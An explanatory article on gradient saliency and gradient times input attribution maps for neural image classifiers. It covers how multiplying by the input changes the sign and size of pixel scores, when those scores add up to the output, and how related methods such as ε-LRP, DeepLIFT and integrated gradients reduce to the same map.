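# Gradient times input compared with plain gradient saliency: effects on sign, size and stability

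## What do gradient saliency and gradient times input measure?

Gradient saliency and gradient times input are two methods for explaining the output of an image classifier, usually a neural network. Both produce an attribution map, which gives each input value or pixel a score meant to show how much it mattered for the output. Gradient saliency scores a pixel by how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in it. Gradient times input ("the product" for short) multiplies that sensitivity by the pixel's own value. This takes one extra multiplication per input value and often makes the map look cleaner. It also changes the meaning of the scores enough that the two maps can rank the same inputs in opposite orders.

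### From an image to a gradient

A digital colour image is a list of numbers, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, so even a small image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 numbers. For many networks, these values are shifted or rescaled first, so a zero need not mean black. A classifier takes the list and returns a raw score, called a logit, for each class it can recognise, perhaps a thousand. A final step, the softmax, converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one.

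An explanation usually concerns one logit, $S$, most often that of the predicted class. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) preferred the logit to the probability when generating synthetic pictures of a class, because a fall in the other classes' scores can be enough to raise the probability.

If raising a single input value $x_i$ by 0.001 raises the logit $S$ by about 0.002 while the other inputs stay fixed, the partial derivative of $S$ with respect to $x_i$ is about 2. If the logit falls by that amount, the derivative is about −2. The gradient is the list of these derivatives, one per input value.

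Backpropagation, the algorithm also used in training, computes all 12,288 derivatives in one backward pass, whereas nudging the values one at a time would take thousands of runs of the network. The chain rule gives an input's effect along any one path through the network as the product of the derivatives of the steps on that path. The total effect is the sum over all paths. The backward pass works layer by layer from the logit to the image, multiplying and adding as it goes, so it computes any stretch shared by several paths only once.

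In many image networks, the only steps that are not weighted sums are ReLUs, units that output their incoming sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The derivative of a ReLU is 1 when its sum is positive and 0 otherwise. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* gives an example with four units whose incoming sums are 1, 0, −1 and −10. The derivatives arriving from the layer above are 0.4, 1.1, −0.5 and −0.1. Only the first unit has a positive sum, so the backward pass keeps its derivative of 0.4 and sets the other three to zero.

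A ReLU network is piecewise linear. As long as no unit switches on or off, the logit is a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant, and its gradient is the list of those weights. When a unit switches, these weights can change abruptly.

### Two formulas and where they came from

For input value number $i$, the plain gradient and the product are

$$g_i = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i} \qquad\text{and}\qquad x_i\,g_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}.$$

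Gradient saliency is the map made from the gradient $g_i$, usually from its absolute value. To get one score per pixel from three colour values, Simonyan and colleagues took the largest of the three absolute gradients. Captum, a widely used software library for explaining models, also returns absolute values for gradient saliency by default. Gradient times input normally keeps its sign.

Scoring inputs by derivatives is older than deep image classifiers. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, list earlier uses in medical diagnosis, ecological modelling and predicting which chemicals cause mutations. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, made it a general method for explaining single predictions. They differentiated the class probability, not the logit, and kept the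 sign, so a positive entry means that a small increase in the feature raises the probability. The absolute value measures the feature's influence. In one of their examples, a classifier had to separate the flower *Iris versicolor* from two other iris species. The explanations for *Iris setosa* pointed to its smaller petals and those for *Iris virginica* to its larger ones, a difference that a single importance ranking for the whole dataset would hide.

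Simonyan and colleagues applied the method to a deep network trained on 1.2 million photographs. They began with a linear score, $S = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + b$, and took the size of each weight as the importance of its pixel. A deep network is not linear, but near any given image it is approximately a linear function whose weights are the gradient. With the help of a colour-based segmentation step, the resulting maps located objects well enough for a 46.4% error in a 2013 localisation contest, although the network was trained without labels for object positions. The winner, which had such labels, reached 29.9%. This result is evidence that the scores tend to fall on the object, but weaker evidence about what the network used.

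However, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, describe raw gradient maps as visually noisy and only roughly matching the regions a person would pick out.

The product entered the literature as a remedy for this in *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016), which introduced a different method, DeepLIFT, that compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference input. In the introduction, Shrikumar and colleagues remarked that multiplying the gradient by the input substantially improves saliency maps. They also interpreted the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero.

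They supported the improvement with a figure showing a few small photographs. It compared the absolute gradient with only the positive part of gradient times input, so some of the tidiness may have come from dropping the negative scores rather than from multiplying by the input. They also did not recommend gradient times input. On DNA sequences, it missed one of the two patterns that the network had to find, while DeepLIFT found both.

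Smilkov and colleagues warned that it is unclear how much of the extra sharpness in gradient times input maps comes from the model, because a black-and-white edge in the photograph can put an edge into the map even where the gradient has none.

Both maps are still used. In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) included both among the 12 attribution methods they tested on five ImageNet classifiers, one of them a transformer. In the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) define the two side by side, note that each requires a single backward pass, and call the product one of the sensible attributions that need the least computation. Captum includes the product as "a baseline approach", a fair description of its present role as a quick method that newer ones should outperform.

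### Opposite rankings from the same model

A sharper picture alone would be little reason to prefer gradient times input. In *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) argued that the multiplication has a more fundamental justification, using a model simple enough to check by hand.

The model predicts the capital $C$ that an investor will hold in ten years from two investments:

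$$C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2.$$

Suppose the investor puts 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second. The forecast is 105,000 + 10,000 = 115,000 dollars.

| | Amount invested | Gradient | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| First investment | 100,000 | 1.05 | 105,000 |
| Second investment | 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 |

(The paper prints 1,000 for the last product. That is a slip, since 10 times 1,000 is 10,000, and the printed total of 115,000 is right.)

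The second investment matters about nine and a half times as much as the first when measured by the gradient, but the first matters ten and a half times as much as the second when measured by the product. Both rankings are correct. An investor deciding where to put one more dollar should use the gradient, because a dollar grows to 10 in the second investment and to only 1.05 in the first. The product is the better measure for explaining where the 115,000 came from, because the total would drop by 105,000 without the first investment and by only 10,000 without the second.

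The two rankings differ because the product depends on the amounts this investor put in, whereas the gradient of a linear model is the same for every investor. If the second investment were above 10,500 dollars, the product's ranking would match the gradient's, with no change to the model.

Ancona and colleagues call an attribution local if it describes how a small change in a feature would affect the output, and gradient saliency is their example. A global attribution describes the effect of a feature's presence compared with a baseline, the reference input that stands for the feature being absent. In the investment example, the baseline is zero dollars. Montavon and colleagues make much the same distinction with pictures of cars, where sensitivity scores show what makes an image more or less a car, not what makes it a car. Under their interpretation of gradient times input, a feature is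 relevant if it is present in the data and the model reacts to it.

The disagreement goes back to the linear score from which Simonyan and colleagues started. They took the weight $w_i$ as the importance of a pixel. Smilkov and colleagues note that, in a similar formula, $w_ix_i$ makes sense as the pixel's contribution to the total. Both quantities can be called "importance", and much of the argument about which map is better comes from leaving that word undefined. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, recommend comparing local attributions only with local ones and global with global. Many evaluations instead rank both kinds of map in one table, which favours whichever kind suits the test.

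The global question is harder to answer for a deep network than for the investment example. The gradient gives the slope at the actual image, and multiplying it by the input treats that slope as constant all the way down to zero. The slope is constant in a linear model, but in a deep network it may change along the way, and then the products can fail to add up to the change in output between the zero baseline and the image. A map has the property called completeness when its products do add up to that change.

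The terms "local" and "global" have two common meanings. Like Ancona and colleagues, Captum's documentation calls a score without the input factor local and a score with it global. Some of Captum's methods offer multiplication by the input as a setting. *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021) uses the other meaning, in which a local explanation concerns one prediction and a global explanation concerns the model as a whole, so both maps are local.

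### Stable maps and faithful maps

People who compare attribution maps tend to want two things from them, and the two are easy to run together.

A map is stable if it changes little when the image changes slightly and the prediction stays the same. Anani and colleagues describe instability as a case where the model gives two inputs the same prediction but the attribution method gives them different maps. The condition about the prediction matters because, as Nielsen and colleagues point out, the map should change if a tiny alteration flips the network's decision.

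A map is faithful if it reflects what the model relies on. Faithfulness is hard to check because there is no ground truth to compare the map with. Molnar's chapter illustrates this with a photograph of a soup bowl, for which different methods highlight different parts of the picture. Researchers therefore use indirect evidence, such as removal tests, which alter or replace pixels in the order given by a map and record how the output changes.

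A saliency map can easily be stable without being faithful to the model. A map that gives every pixel of every image a score of 1 never changes, but it contains no information about the model. Yeh and colleagues note that this constant map is the best possible one if low sensitivity is the only goal. A map that copies the photograph is a less obvious example. It looks sharp and changes only as much as the photograph does, but it also contains no information about the model. This example is relevant to gradient times input because the photograph is one of the two factors in the product.

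A gradient map can also be unstable yet accurate. Suppose a small ReLU network's logit is the larger of two input values. At the input (0.51, 0.50), the logit is 0.51 and the gradient is (1, 0), since only the first value affects the logit under small changes. If each value moves by 0.01, to (0.50, 0.51), the logit is still 0.51, but the gradient becomes (0, 1). Both maps correctly identify the value that affects the output, so the instability comes from the model. A smoother map that assigned 0.5 to each value would be more stable, but it would misrepresent the effect of tiny changes at either point.

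Faithfulness is always relative to some kind of change to the image, so a gradient map can be perfect for one kind and poor for another. Yeh and colleagues measure how unfaithful a map is to a chosen set of alterations, and call this infidelity. They use the map to predict how much each alteration will change the output, then average the squared errors. If the alterations are vanishingly small changes to one value at a time, the plain gradient has the lowest infidelity. If each alteration sets one value to zero, the best map, once multiplied by the input, gives the exact drop in output from zeroing that value alone. Gradient times input equals that drop in a linear model but only approximates it in general.

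Making a map more stable may help or hurt its faithfulness. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) warns that faithfulness can drop as sensitivity falls. The extreme case is a constant map, which stays the same whatever the input. Yeh and colleagues found that moderately averaging a method's maps over images close to the original improved both stability and faithfulness in most of their experiments, so some of a map's instability is apparently noise that also makes it less faithful. Anani and colleagues therefore score the two properties separately. They measure robustness as the share of pixels whose labels as important or unimportant provably stay the same under small perturbations, and faithfulness as how far the model's confidence falls as they delete the top-ranked pixels.

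## What does multiplying by the input do to the sign and size of a pixel's score?

Both amounts in the investment example were positive, so multiplying by them changed the sizes of the scores and left the signs alone. Image values can be negative, depending on the encoding. One common encoding divides the usual 0-to-255 brightness by 255, so that black is 0 and white is 1. Another goes on to standardise each colour channel, which means subtracting the channel's average over the training images and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of spread. For ImageNet, the large photograph collection behind many classifiers, the usual figures for red are a mean of 0.485 and a deviation of 0.229:

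$$z = \frac{x - 0.485}{0.229}.$$

Black becomes about −2.12 and white about 2.25.

### Where the product flips the sign

When pixel values lie between 0 and 1, multiplying by the input keeps the gradient's sign or makes the score zero. When the values are standardised, pixels darker than the mean have negative values, so their scores have the opposite sign to their gradients.

| Pixel | Gradient | Product, values 0 to 1 | Product, standardised |
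|---|---|---|---|
| Brighter than the mean | + | + | + |
| Brighter than the mean | − | − | − |
| Darker than the mean | + | + | − |
| Darker than the mean | − | − | + |

A positive gradient means that brightening the pixel slightly would raise the logit, and a negative gradient means that darkening it slightly would. A positive product of gradient and input means that the pixel's current value raises the logit compared with a value of zero, as estimated from the slope at the actual image. In the last row of the table, the pixel is darker than average and the logit rises with darkness, so its score is positive. *Explaining El Niño Forecasts with the Average Gradient Outer Product* (2026) gives the example of the model $f = x_1 - x_2$ at the input (1, −1). The output is 2 and the gradient is (1, −1), but both inputs contribute +1 because the second input and its gradient are both −1.

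These sign flips matter a good deal when input values can be positive or negative. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) trained a network to forecast the Lorenz system, a chaotic system with three variables, two of which take both positive and negative values. Gradient scores had almost no correlation with scores from gradient times input and closely related methods (−0.08 to 0.02). The correlation rose to as much as 0.35 when the signs of the scores were ignored.

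*Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience* (2021) compared gradient-times-input and plain gradient maps with known contributions. Its 458 inputs imitated sea-surface temperatures around the globe, with a mean of zero, and the output was a sum of one known function per input. Over 100,000 test cases, the average correlation with the true contributions was about 0.8 for gradient times input and about zero for the plain gradient. In one case, the gradient was negative over the eastern tropical Pacific, where the true contributions were positive. The benchmark defined contributions relative to zero, so this mismatch doesn't prove the gradient was wrong. But anyone who took the negative slopes as evidence against the output would have gotten the sign of the contributions wrong over much of the Pacific.

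### Dark balls and bright balls

The handwritten digits in MNIST are always white, so a positive gradient reliably counts in favour of a class. In photographs, the gradient's sign can change with the colours of the object and background. Smilkov and colleagues give the example of a ball, which has negative gradients when it is dark on a bright background and positive ones when it is white on a darker background. They suggest this may be one reason why the absolute values of gradients gave clearer pictures on ImageNet.

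Whether multiplying by the input fixes the problem depends on how pixel values are encoded. In a toy model, the logit is the absolute difference in brightness between ball and ground, $S = |b - g|$. If dark is 0.1 and bright is 0.9, a dark ball on bright ground and a bright ball on dark ground both have a logit of 0.8. Standardising with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, chosen for round numbers, changes the two brightness values to −1.6 and 1.6. It also shrinks each gradient to a quarter of its size, because one standardised unit equals 0.25 units of brightness.

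| | Gradient, values 0 to 1 | Product, values 0 to 1 | Product, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark ball | −1 | −0.1 | +0.4 |
| Its bright ground | +1 | +0.9 | +0.4 |
| Bright ball | +1 | +0.9 | +0.4 |
| Its dark ground | −1 | −0.1 | +0.4 |

With pixel values between 0 and 1, the dark ball's score is still negative after the multiplication, and it is now one-ninth the size of the bright ball's. With standardised values both balls score +0.4, but this corrects the dark ball's sign only because ball and ground lie on opposite sides of the mean. A light-grey ball of brightness 0.6 on the same bright ground is still darker than its surroundings, so its gradient is still negative, but its standardised value is +0.4 and its score is therefore −0.1. The standardised value depends on how a pixel differs from the average tone of the training images, whereas the toy model's gradient depends on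 how it differs from its neighbours.

Taking the absolute value of the gradient treats the two balls alike without any multiplication. Llorente, Boal and Sánchez-Úbeda (2023) object in *A matter of attitude* that this discards useful information about whether a region should be brighter or darker to raise the score. They mapped the positive and negative gradients separately, then painted pixels black in the order of the positive map and recorded how often the network kept its original prediction. The average over the whole deletion was 0.14 for a small network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, compared with 0.23 when they followed the order of the absolute map. For ConvNeXt, a much stronger network, it was 0.37 compared with 0.49. Painting pixels white in the order of the negative map gave similar gains.

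Part of this advantage is expected, since a positive gradient already predicts that blackening the pixel will lower the class score. Still, the result shows that the sign remains informative for changes far larger than the tiny ones that define a gradient. Llorente and colleagues did not test the product in this way.

### The tone that cannot score

A value of zero gives a score of zero, however steep the gradient. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, use a small linear model,

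$$f = a_1 + 10a_2 - 100a_3 + 1000a_4 + b,$$

at the values (3, 2, 1, 0). The gradients are 1, 10, −100 and 1000, and the products are 3, 20, −100 and 0. The input with by far the largest gradient receives nothing.

In a photograph with values between 0 and 1, black pixels always score zero because their input value is zero. Smilkov and colleagues point out that the product will therefore never highlight a black ball on a white background, even if the classifier correctly recognises the ball. Standardising the pixel values moves the zero score to another tone. The table shows the number that multiplies the red gradient for five levels of red.

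| Red level | Multiplier, values 0 to 1 | Multiplier, standardised |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | −2.12 |
| Dark (0.25) | 0.25 | −1.03 |
| Mean (0.485) | 0.485 | 0 |
| Light (0.75) | 0.75 | 1.16 |
| White | 1 | 2.25 |

A black pixel always scores zero under the first encoding, but under the second it has almost the largest multiplier in magnitude. The usual means for green and blue, 0.456 and 0.406, are a little lower than the mean for red, so the only colour that always scores zero in all three channels is a slightly brownish grey.

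The suppression grows gradually as a pixel's value approaches that point. At a red level of 0.5, the standardised multiplier is 0.07, so the pixel needs a gradient about 32 times as steep as a black pixel's to get a score of the same size.

### Turning three colour scores into one

A colour pixel has three scores, but most published maps show a single value for it. Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest absolute gradient. For gradient times input, Shrikumar and colleagues and Kim and colleagues added the three scores, while the software library Xplique averages them by default in its *Gradient ⊙ Input* method. According to *Guided AbsoluteGrad* (2024), some methods drop negative gradients, some add them in and some make them positive.

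These choices can determine which pixels stand out. Suppose a model measures redness as $S = 2r - g - b$, so every pixel has the gradient (2, −1, −1). Compare a red pixel (0.9, 0.1, 0.1) with a grey one (0.5, 0.5, 0.5).

| | Red pixel | Grey pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Three products | 1.8, −0.1, −0.1 | 1.0, −0.5, −0.5 |
| Sum with signs | 1.6 | 0 |
| Largest absolute value | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Sum of absolute values | 2.0 | 2.0 |

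The signed sum is the pixel's actual contribution in this model, where grey adds nothing to redness. If we take absolute values before summing, the positive and negative contributions no longer cancel, and the grey pixel gets the same score as the red one. The plain gradient gives the two pixels equal scores under all of these rules, because its three values are the same for both.

Taking absolute values also removes the sign flips described earlier. The absolute product equals the absolute gradient times the absolute input, so multiplying by the input changes only the size of the score. A map can instead keep only the positive part of the product. With standardised values, this map combines bright pixels that would raise the class score if they were brighter with dark pixels that would raise it if they were darker, and it leaves out everything that counts against the class.

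### Edges that come from the photograph

Smilkov and colleagues warn that multiplying by the input can create edges in the map that come from the image, not the gradient. For example, four neighbouring pixels might have brightness 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, all with a gradient of 0.3. The gradient map is flat, but the products are 0.03, 0.03, 0.27 and 0.27, so the scores increase ninefold at the edge in the photograph.

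If the four are standardised red values with the same gradient of 0.3 per standardised unit, the products are about −0.50, −0.50, 0.54 and 0.54, so the edge is now a change of sign. Taking absolute values nearly removes it. But edges in real photographs are seldom perfectly abrupt, so the values of the pixels in between pass through the mean, where the product is zero, and this leaves a thin dark line along the outline.

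Nielsen and colleagues describe the input as a filter that does not depend on the model and may reduce noise in the map. This fairly describes why the product looks cleaner. On a dark background with values near zero, scattered gradients nearly disappear, whether they were meaningless or reflected something the network uses. The photograph would be visible in the map in the same way if the gradients came from a network with random weights. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) lists a tendency to behave like an edge detector as one of the product's known problems.

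In a linear model that gives all four pixels the same weight, the bright pixels add nine times as much to the logit as the dark ones, so the edge in the gradient times input map accurately reflects their contributions. It doesn't show that the network has detected an edge, because the difference in scores comes entirely from the brightness of the input.

### Black squares, dark glasses and grey owls

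Suppressing a tone does little harm if the tone never matters to the model. Brocki and Chung (2020), in *Input Bias in Rectified Gradients and Modified Saliency Maps*, constructed a test in which the suppressed tone clearly does matter. They tested Rectified Gradient, whose last step is multiplication by the input, rather than gradient times input alone.

Kim and colleagues designed Rectified Gradient to remove noise. Its backward pass lets the gradient through a ReLU only where the unit's output times the gradient reaching it exceeds a threshold, such as the 98th percentile for that layer. At the image, the method multiplies the remaining gradient by the pixel values and sets negative results to zero. Brocki and Chung compared it with a version without the final multiplication.

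Brocki and Chung took 4,000 photographs from a ten-class subset of ImageNet, put black squares on a random 2,000 of them and trained a small network to tell the two groups apart. The network reached 99.8% accuracy on test images. Because the squares were assigned at random, only they distinguished the two groups, so a faithful map should highlight them. In the Rectified Gradient maps, every score inside the squares was exactly zero. When they removed the multiplication by the input, the squares appeared in the maps.

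The second experiment used CelebA, a set of celebrity face photographs, and a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs it. This model has no class logit, so Brocki and Chung scored how well the code matched a direction representing "eyeglasses". When the gradient was multiplied by the input, the maps highlighted the area around dark glasses and suppressed the glasses. The third experiment used ResNet50, a 50-layer ImageNet classifier, with pixel values scaled from −0.5 to 0.5. Zero was then a middle grey, and the maps gave low scores to the grey parts of great grey owls.

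The faces and owls are only a few examples, judged mostly by eye. The squares are much better evidence, because Brocki and Chung knew what the network had to rely on. If black is encoded as 0, the bare product is zero inside the squares whatever the gradient. The experiment shows that a network can still rely on those pixels.

Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, tested gradient times input on images containing square and circular frames. A network had to decide which kind of frame covered more area. With frames encoded as 1 and the background as 0, the product's correlation with the known contributions was 0.5 to 0.6 in the examples they showed. They then encoded the frames as 0 and the background as −1 and trained a new network. This time the product gave the bodies of the frames a score of zero and highlighted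 only their outlines. Those outlines must consist of background pixels just outside the frames, since every pixel of a frame has the value zero.

### When zero is the right score

Defenders of the product can reply that a zero score is correct if zero means "absent". In the DNA experiment by Shrikumar and colleagues, each position in the sequence has four values, with a 1 for the base that is present and a 0 for the other three. The product keeps the gradient for the base that is present and removes the other three, as a measure of contribution should. The frames encoded as 1 are a similar case. Mamalakis and colleagues accept that the product may be more informative if people read it as a comparison with a blank image.

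Higgs and colleagues extend the argument to standardised data. A variable close to its mean gives little reason to predict anything other than the mean outcome, so it rightly receives little credit. They caution that the mean may be a state that never occurs.

The same reasoning applies to the black squares. Compared with an entirely black image, a black square adds nothing, and it is visible because the picture around it is brighter. In the toy model, a ball of brightness 0 on a background of 0.9 has a logit of 0.9, and gradient times input assigns all of it to the background. This would also explain the highlighted area around the dark glasses. The map may be right as a comparison with a black image, but it does little to show whether the network used the glasses.

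Brocki and Chung also consider the defence that multiplying by the input gives cleaner maps when the object is bright. They reply that anyone who knows the object is bright should build that knowledge into the model.

The answer therefore depends on what zero represents in the data. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) notes that every choice of baseline involves assumptions. When zero is black, it means no ink in an image of a white digit on a black background, but in a photograph of someone wearing sunglasses it represents the sunglasses. With standardised ImageNet values, zero is a brownish grey that nobody chose to represent absence, since it is a by-product of preparing the images for training.

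## When can the product be read as a pixel's contribution to the output?

Reading a pixel's score as its contribution compared with zero assumes that the score correctly measures the effect of changing the pixel from zero to its actual value. This is true in a linear model. In one family of deep networks, individual scores can be wrong, but they add up to the correct total change in output. In most classifiers, neither the individual scores nor their total is correct, and networks with one or two inputs are enough to show why.

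### Exact shares in a linear model

In a linear model, $S = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + b$, the gradient for input $i$ is its weight $w_i$, so the product is $w_ix_i$. Setting $x_i$ to zero lowers the output by this amount, whatever the other inputs are. Setting several inputs to zero lowers it by the sum of their scores. The scores leave out the constant $b$, which is the output when every input is zero, so they add up to $S(x) - S(0)$ and the map is complete.

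Sundararajan, Taly and Yan note in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) that practitioners regularly debug linear models by inspecting the product of each weight and its input. In a deep network, the gradient is the natural counterpart of those weights, so gradient times input is a reasonable starting point.

Ancona and colleagues generalized the property of groups into a requirement called Sensitivity-n, under which the scores for every group of $n$ inputs must add up to the change in output when the group is set to zero. They proved that the product and the more elaborate methods they studied meet this requirement for every $n$ only if the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task. A shallow network that they trained to classify film reviews behaved almost linearly, with each word contributing independently of its context, and all the methods gave equivalent scores.

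### One slope for the whole distance

For other models, the usual justification is a first-order Taylor approximation, which follows the slope at the image all the way to zero:

$$S(0) \approx S(x) - \sum_i x_i g_i, \qquad\text{so}\qquad S(x) - S(0) \approx \sum_i x_i g_i.$$

*A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) rewrites fourteen methods as Taylor expansions, which makes clear what each one leaves out. The product keeps only the first-order terms and drops those for how an input's slope changes with its own value and for interactions between inputs.

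The simplest interaction is $S = x_1x_2$. At (1, 1) the gradient is (1, 1), so each input scores 1. Each score is correct as the effect of removing that input alone, since zeroing either one takes the output from 1 to 0. But the scores can't both be shares of the output, because they sum to 2 and the output is only 1 higher than its baseline value of 0.

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so the error in the first-order approximation comes from units that switch on or off between the image and an all-zero input, not from curvature. The approximation is only reliable near the image, and an all-zero input is far from a typical photograph.

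### ReLU networks without biases

There is one important case in which no unit switches. A bias is a constant that a unit adds to its weighted sum before applying the ReLU. If a network has no biases, doubling the input doubles every sum in the first layer. The ReLUs still block the negative sums and pass on the positive ones, now twice as large, so the next layer's sums double too, and eventually the logit does. The same goes for any positive factor $t$:

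$$S(tx) = t\,S(x).$$

As the input shrinks towards zero, then, every active unit stays active and every inactive one stays inactive. Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, get completeness from this equation in one step. Differentiating both sides with respect to $t$ and setting $t = 1$ gives

$$\sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i} = S(x).$$

Since $S(0) = 0$ in such a network, the scores add up to exactly the change in output from the zero baseline. The proof needs the gradient to exist at $x$, which it does unless a unit is exactly at its switching point. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2021) shows that the scaling property still holds with convolutions, max pooling, average pooling and leaky ReLUs, so it applies to many standard image networks once their biases are removed.

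Take $S = \text{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2)$ at (1, 0.5). The incoming sum is 1.5, so the unit is on and the gradient is (2, −1). The scores are 2 and −0.5, and they add up to the output, 1.5. (Sarpong and Commey write that the product is complete only when the model is linear. This example is a counterexample, because the ReLU makes the model nonlinear.)

Completeness constrains only the total of the scores. In the same example, $x_1$ has a score of 2, but setting it to zero makes the incoming sum negative and lowers the output by only 1.5, from 1.5 to 0. A rule that gave the whole output to the top-left pixel of every image would also be complete.

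### What the biases contribute

Adding a bias of −1 inside the ReLU gives $S = \text{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2 - 1)$, which is 0.5 at (1, 0.5). The unit is still on, so the gradient is still (2, −1) and the scores still add up to 1.5. But the output at zero is 0, so the scores should add up to 0.5. The first input alone scores 2, four times that amount.

The bias accounts for the missing −1. In *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019), Srinivas and Fleuret prove that this always works out exactly in a ReLU network, if each bias $b_j$ gets a score in the same way as an input:

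$$S(x) = \sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i} + \sum_j b_j\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial b_j}.$$

In the example, this equation becomes 0.5 = 1.5 − 1. A gradient times input map shows only the first sum. Biases cause a problem when they affect whether a unit is on, but a constant added after the last ReLU does not, because it changes $S(x)$ and $S(0)$ equally.

The product omits the bias's contribution, which can be much larger than the output. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives the example of a single ReLU with a bias of −10. At an input of 10.01, the output is 0.01, but the product gives the input a score of 10.01 because it omits the −10 from the bias.

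Looking at a network's explicit bias parameters may not reveal how large this part is, because many image networks also use batch normalisation. Batch normalisation shifts and rescales the values inside the network using averages collected during training, and these shifts act as biases too. Srinivas and Fleuret observed that in practical networks these implicit biases are often much larger than the explicit ones.

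Gupta and Arora report a more encouraging result from VGG-19, a 19-layer ImageNet network with biases. For a randomly selected image, they found a roughly linear relationship between the sum of the pixel scores and the logit. They concluded that the product is approximately complete up to a scaling factor, and used this to compare a pixel's scores across classes. The evidence is thin because the plot covers only one image, and they say they have no theory to explain it. Because the scaling factor is unknown, a score of 2 need not mean two units of logit. Even a perfectly linear relationship would describe only the total, and would not guarantee that the individual scores divide the network's output correctly among the pixels.

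### Normalisation and attention in transformers

More generally, if scaling the input by $t$ multiplies the output by $t^k$, the differentiation used in the proof for bias-free networks shows that the products add up to $k$ times the output. For $S = x_1x_2$, $k$ is 2, which is why the scores added up to 2 when the output was 1.

Transformers, the architecture behind language models and many recent image classifiers, contain a component for which $k$ is almost exactly 0. LayerNorm subtracts the mean from a set of values and divides them by their standard deviation, so doubling all the values leaves its output practically unchanged. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, worked out what this does to the sum of the products when they pass backwards through the layer:

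$$\text{sum below} = \left(1 - \frac{\text{Var}}{\epsilon + \text{Var}}\right)\times\text{sum above}.$$

Here Var is the variance of the incoming values and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and an $\epsilon$ of 0.00001, about one hundred-thousandth of the sum remains. Individual scores can still be large, but the positive and negative ones cancel almost completely, so they can't be interpreted as parts of the logit.

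Attention heads also break completeness. Each head outputs a weighted average of values computed from different parts of the input, and the weights also depend on the input, so the head multiplies one function of the input by another, much like $x_1x_2$.

Ali and colleagues propose treating the attention weights and the LayerNorm divisor as constants during the backward pass, then computing gradient times input as usual. Attention and LayerNorm then behave like linear layers, and the method requires no extra computation. However, the map leaves out any effect that part of an image has on the output by changing the attention weights.

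### Methods that give the same map

Several methods that are described quite differently reduce to gradient times input under certain conditions. One is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the logit's value among the units below, layer by layer, down to the pixels. In the ε-LRP version, each unit divides its share among its inputs in proportion to their weighted values, and a small constant ε keeps the division stable when the unit's sum is near zero.

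In the example with the bias, the output unit distributes 0.5, the sum 2 − 0.5 − 1. The first input gets 2/0.5 of the 0.5, which is 2. The second gets −0.5 and the bias gets −1. The product gives the same scores.

Shrikumar and colleagues showed in 2016 why ε-LRP matches gradient times input in ReLU networks. An active ReLU outputs exactly its incoming sum, so dividing by the sum in one layer cancels the multiplication by the unit's output in the layer above. This leaves the input times the weights along all active paths, which is the input times the gradient. The cancellation fails with other nonlinearities, where ε-LRP in effect replaces a unit's slope with the ratio of its output to its incoming sum. A sigmoid is an S-shaped function that equals 0.5 at zero, so a sum of 0.01 gives a ratio of about 50, although the slope there is 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that ε-LRP failed to produce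 meaningful maps for networks built from such units.

DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues introduced, also works backwards through the network, but it uses each unit's difference from its baseline value. Its Rescale rule replaces the slope of a nonlinearity with the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its incoming sum. If the baseline is zero and the network has no biases, every unit's baseline value is zero, and for a ReLU this ratio equals the slope.

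Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the image and multiplies the average by the difference between the two:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha.$$

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, since adding up the slopes along a path gives the total change in the output between its ends. Software replaces the integral with an average of the gradients at $m$ evenly spaced points, the last of which is the image. With $m = 1$ and a zero baseline, the result is gradient times input.

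| Method | Same scores as gradient times input if |
|---|---|
| ε-LRP | all nonlinearities are ReLUs, no unit multiplies signals together, each unit's sum includes its bias, and ε is negligible |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale rule) | all nonlinearities are ReLUs, no unit multiplies signals together, there are no biases, and the baseline is zero |
| Integrated gradients | the baseline is zero, and either the average uses only the image itself or $S(tx) = tS(x)$ |

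A benchmark that lists ε-LRP and gradient times input as separate methods on a ReLU network may therefore include the same map twice, so agreement between them is not independent evidence for either.

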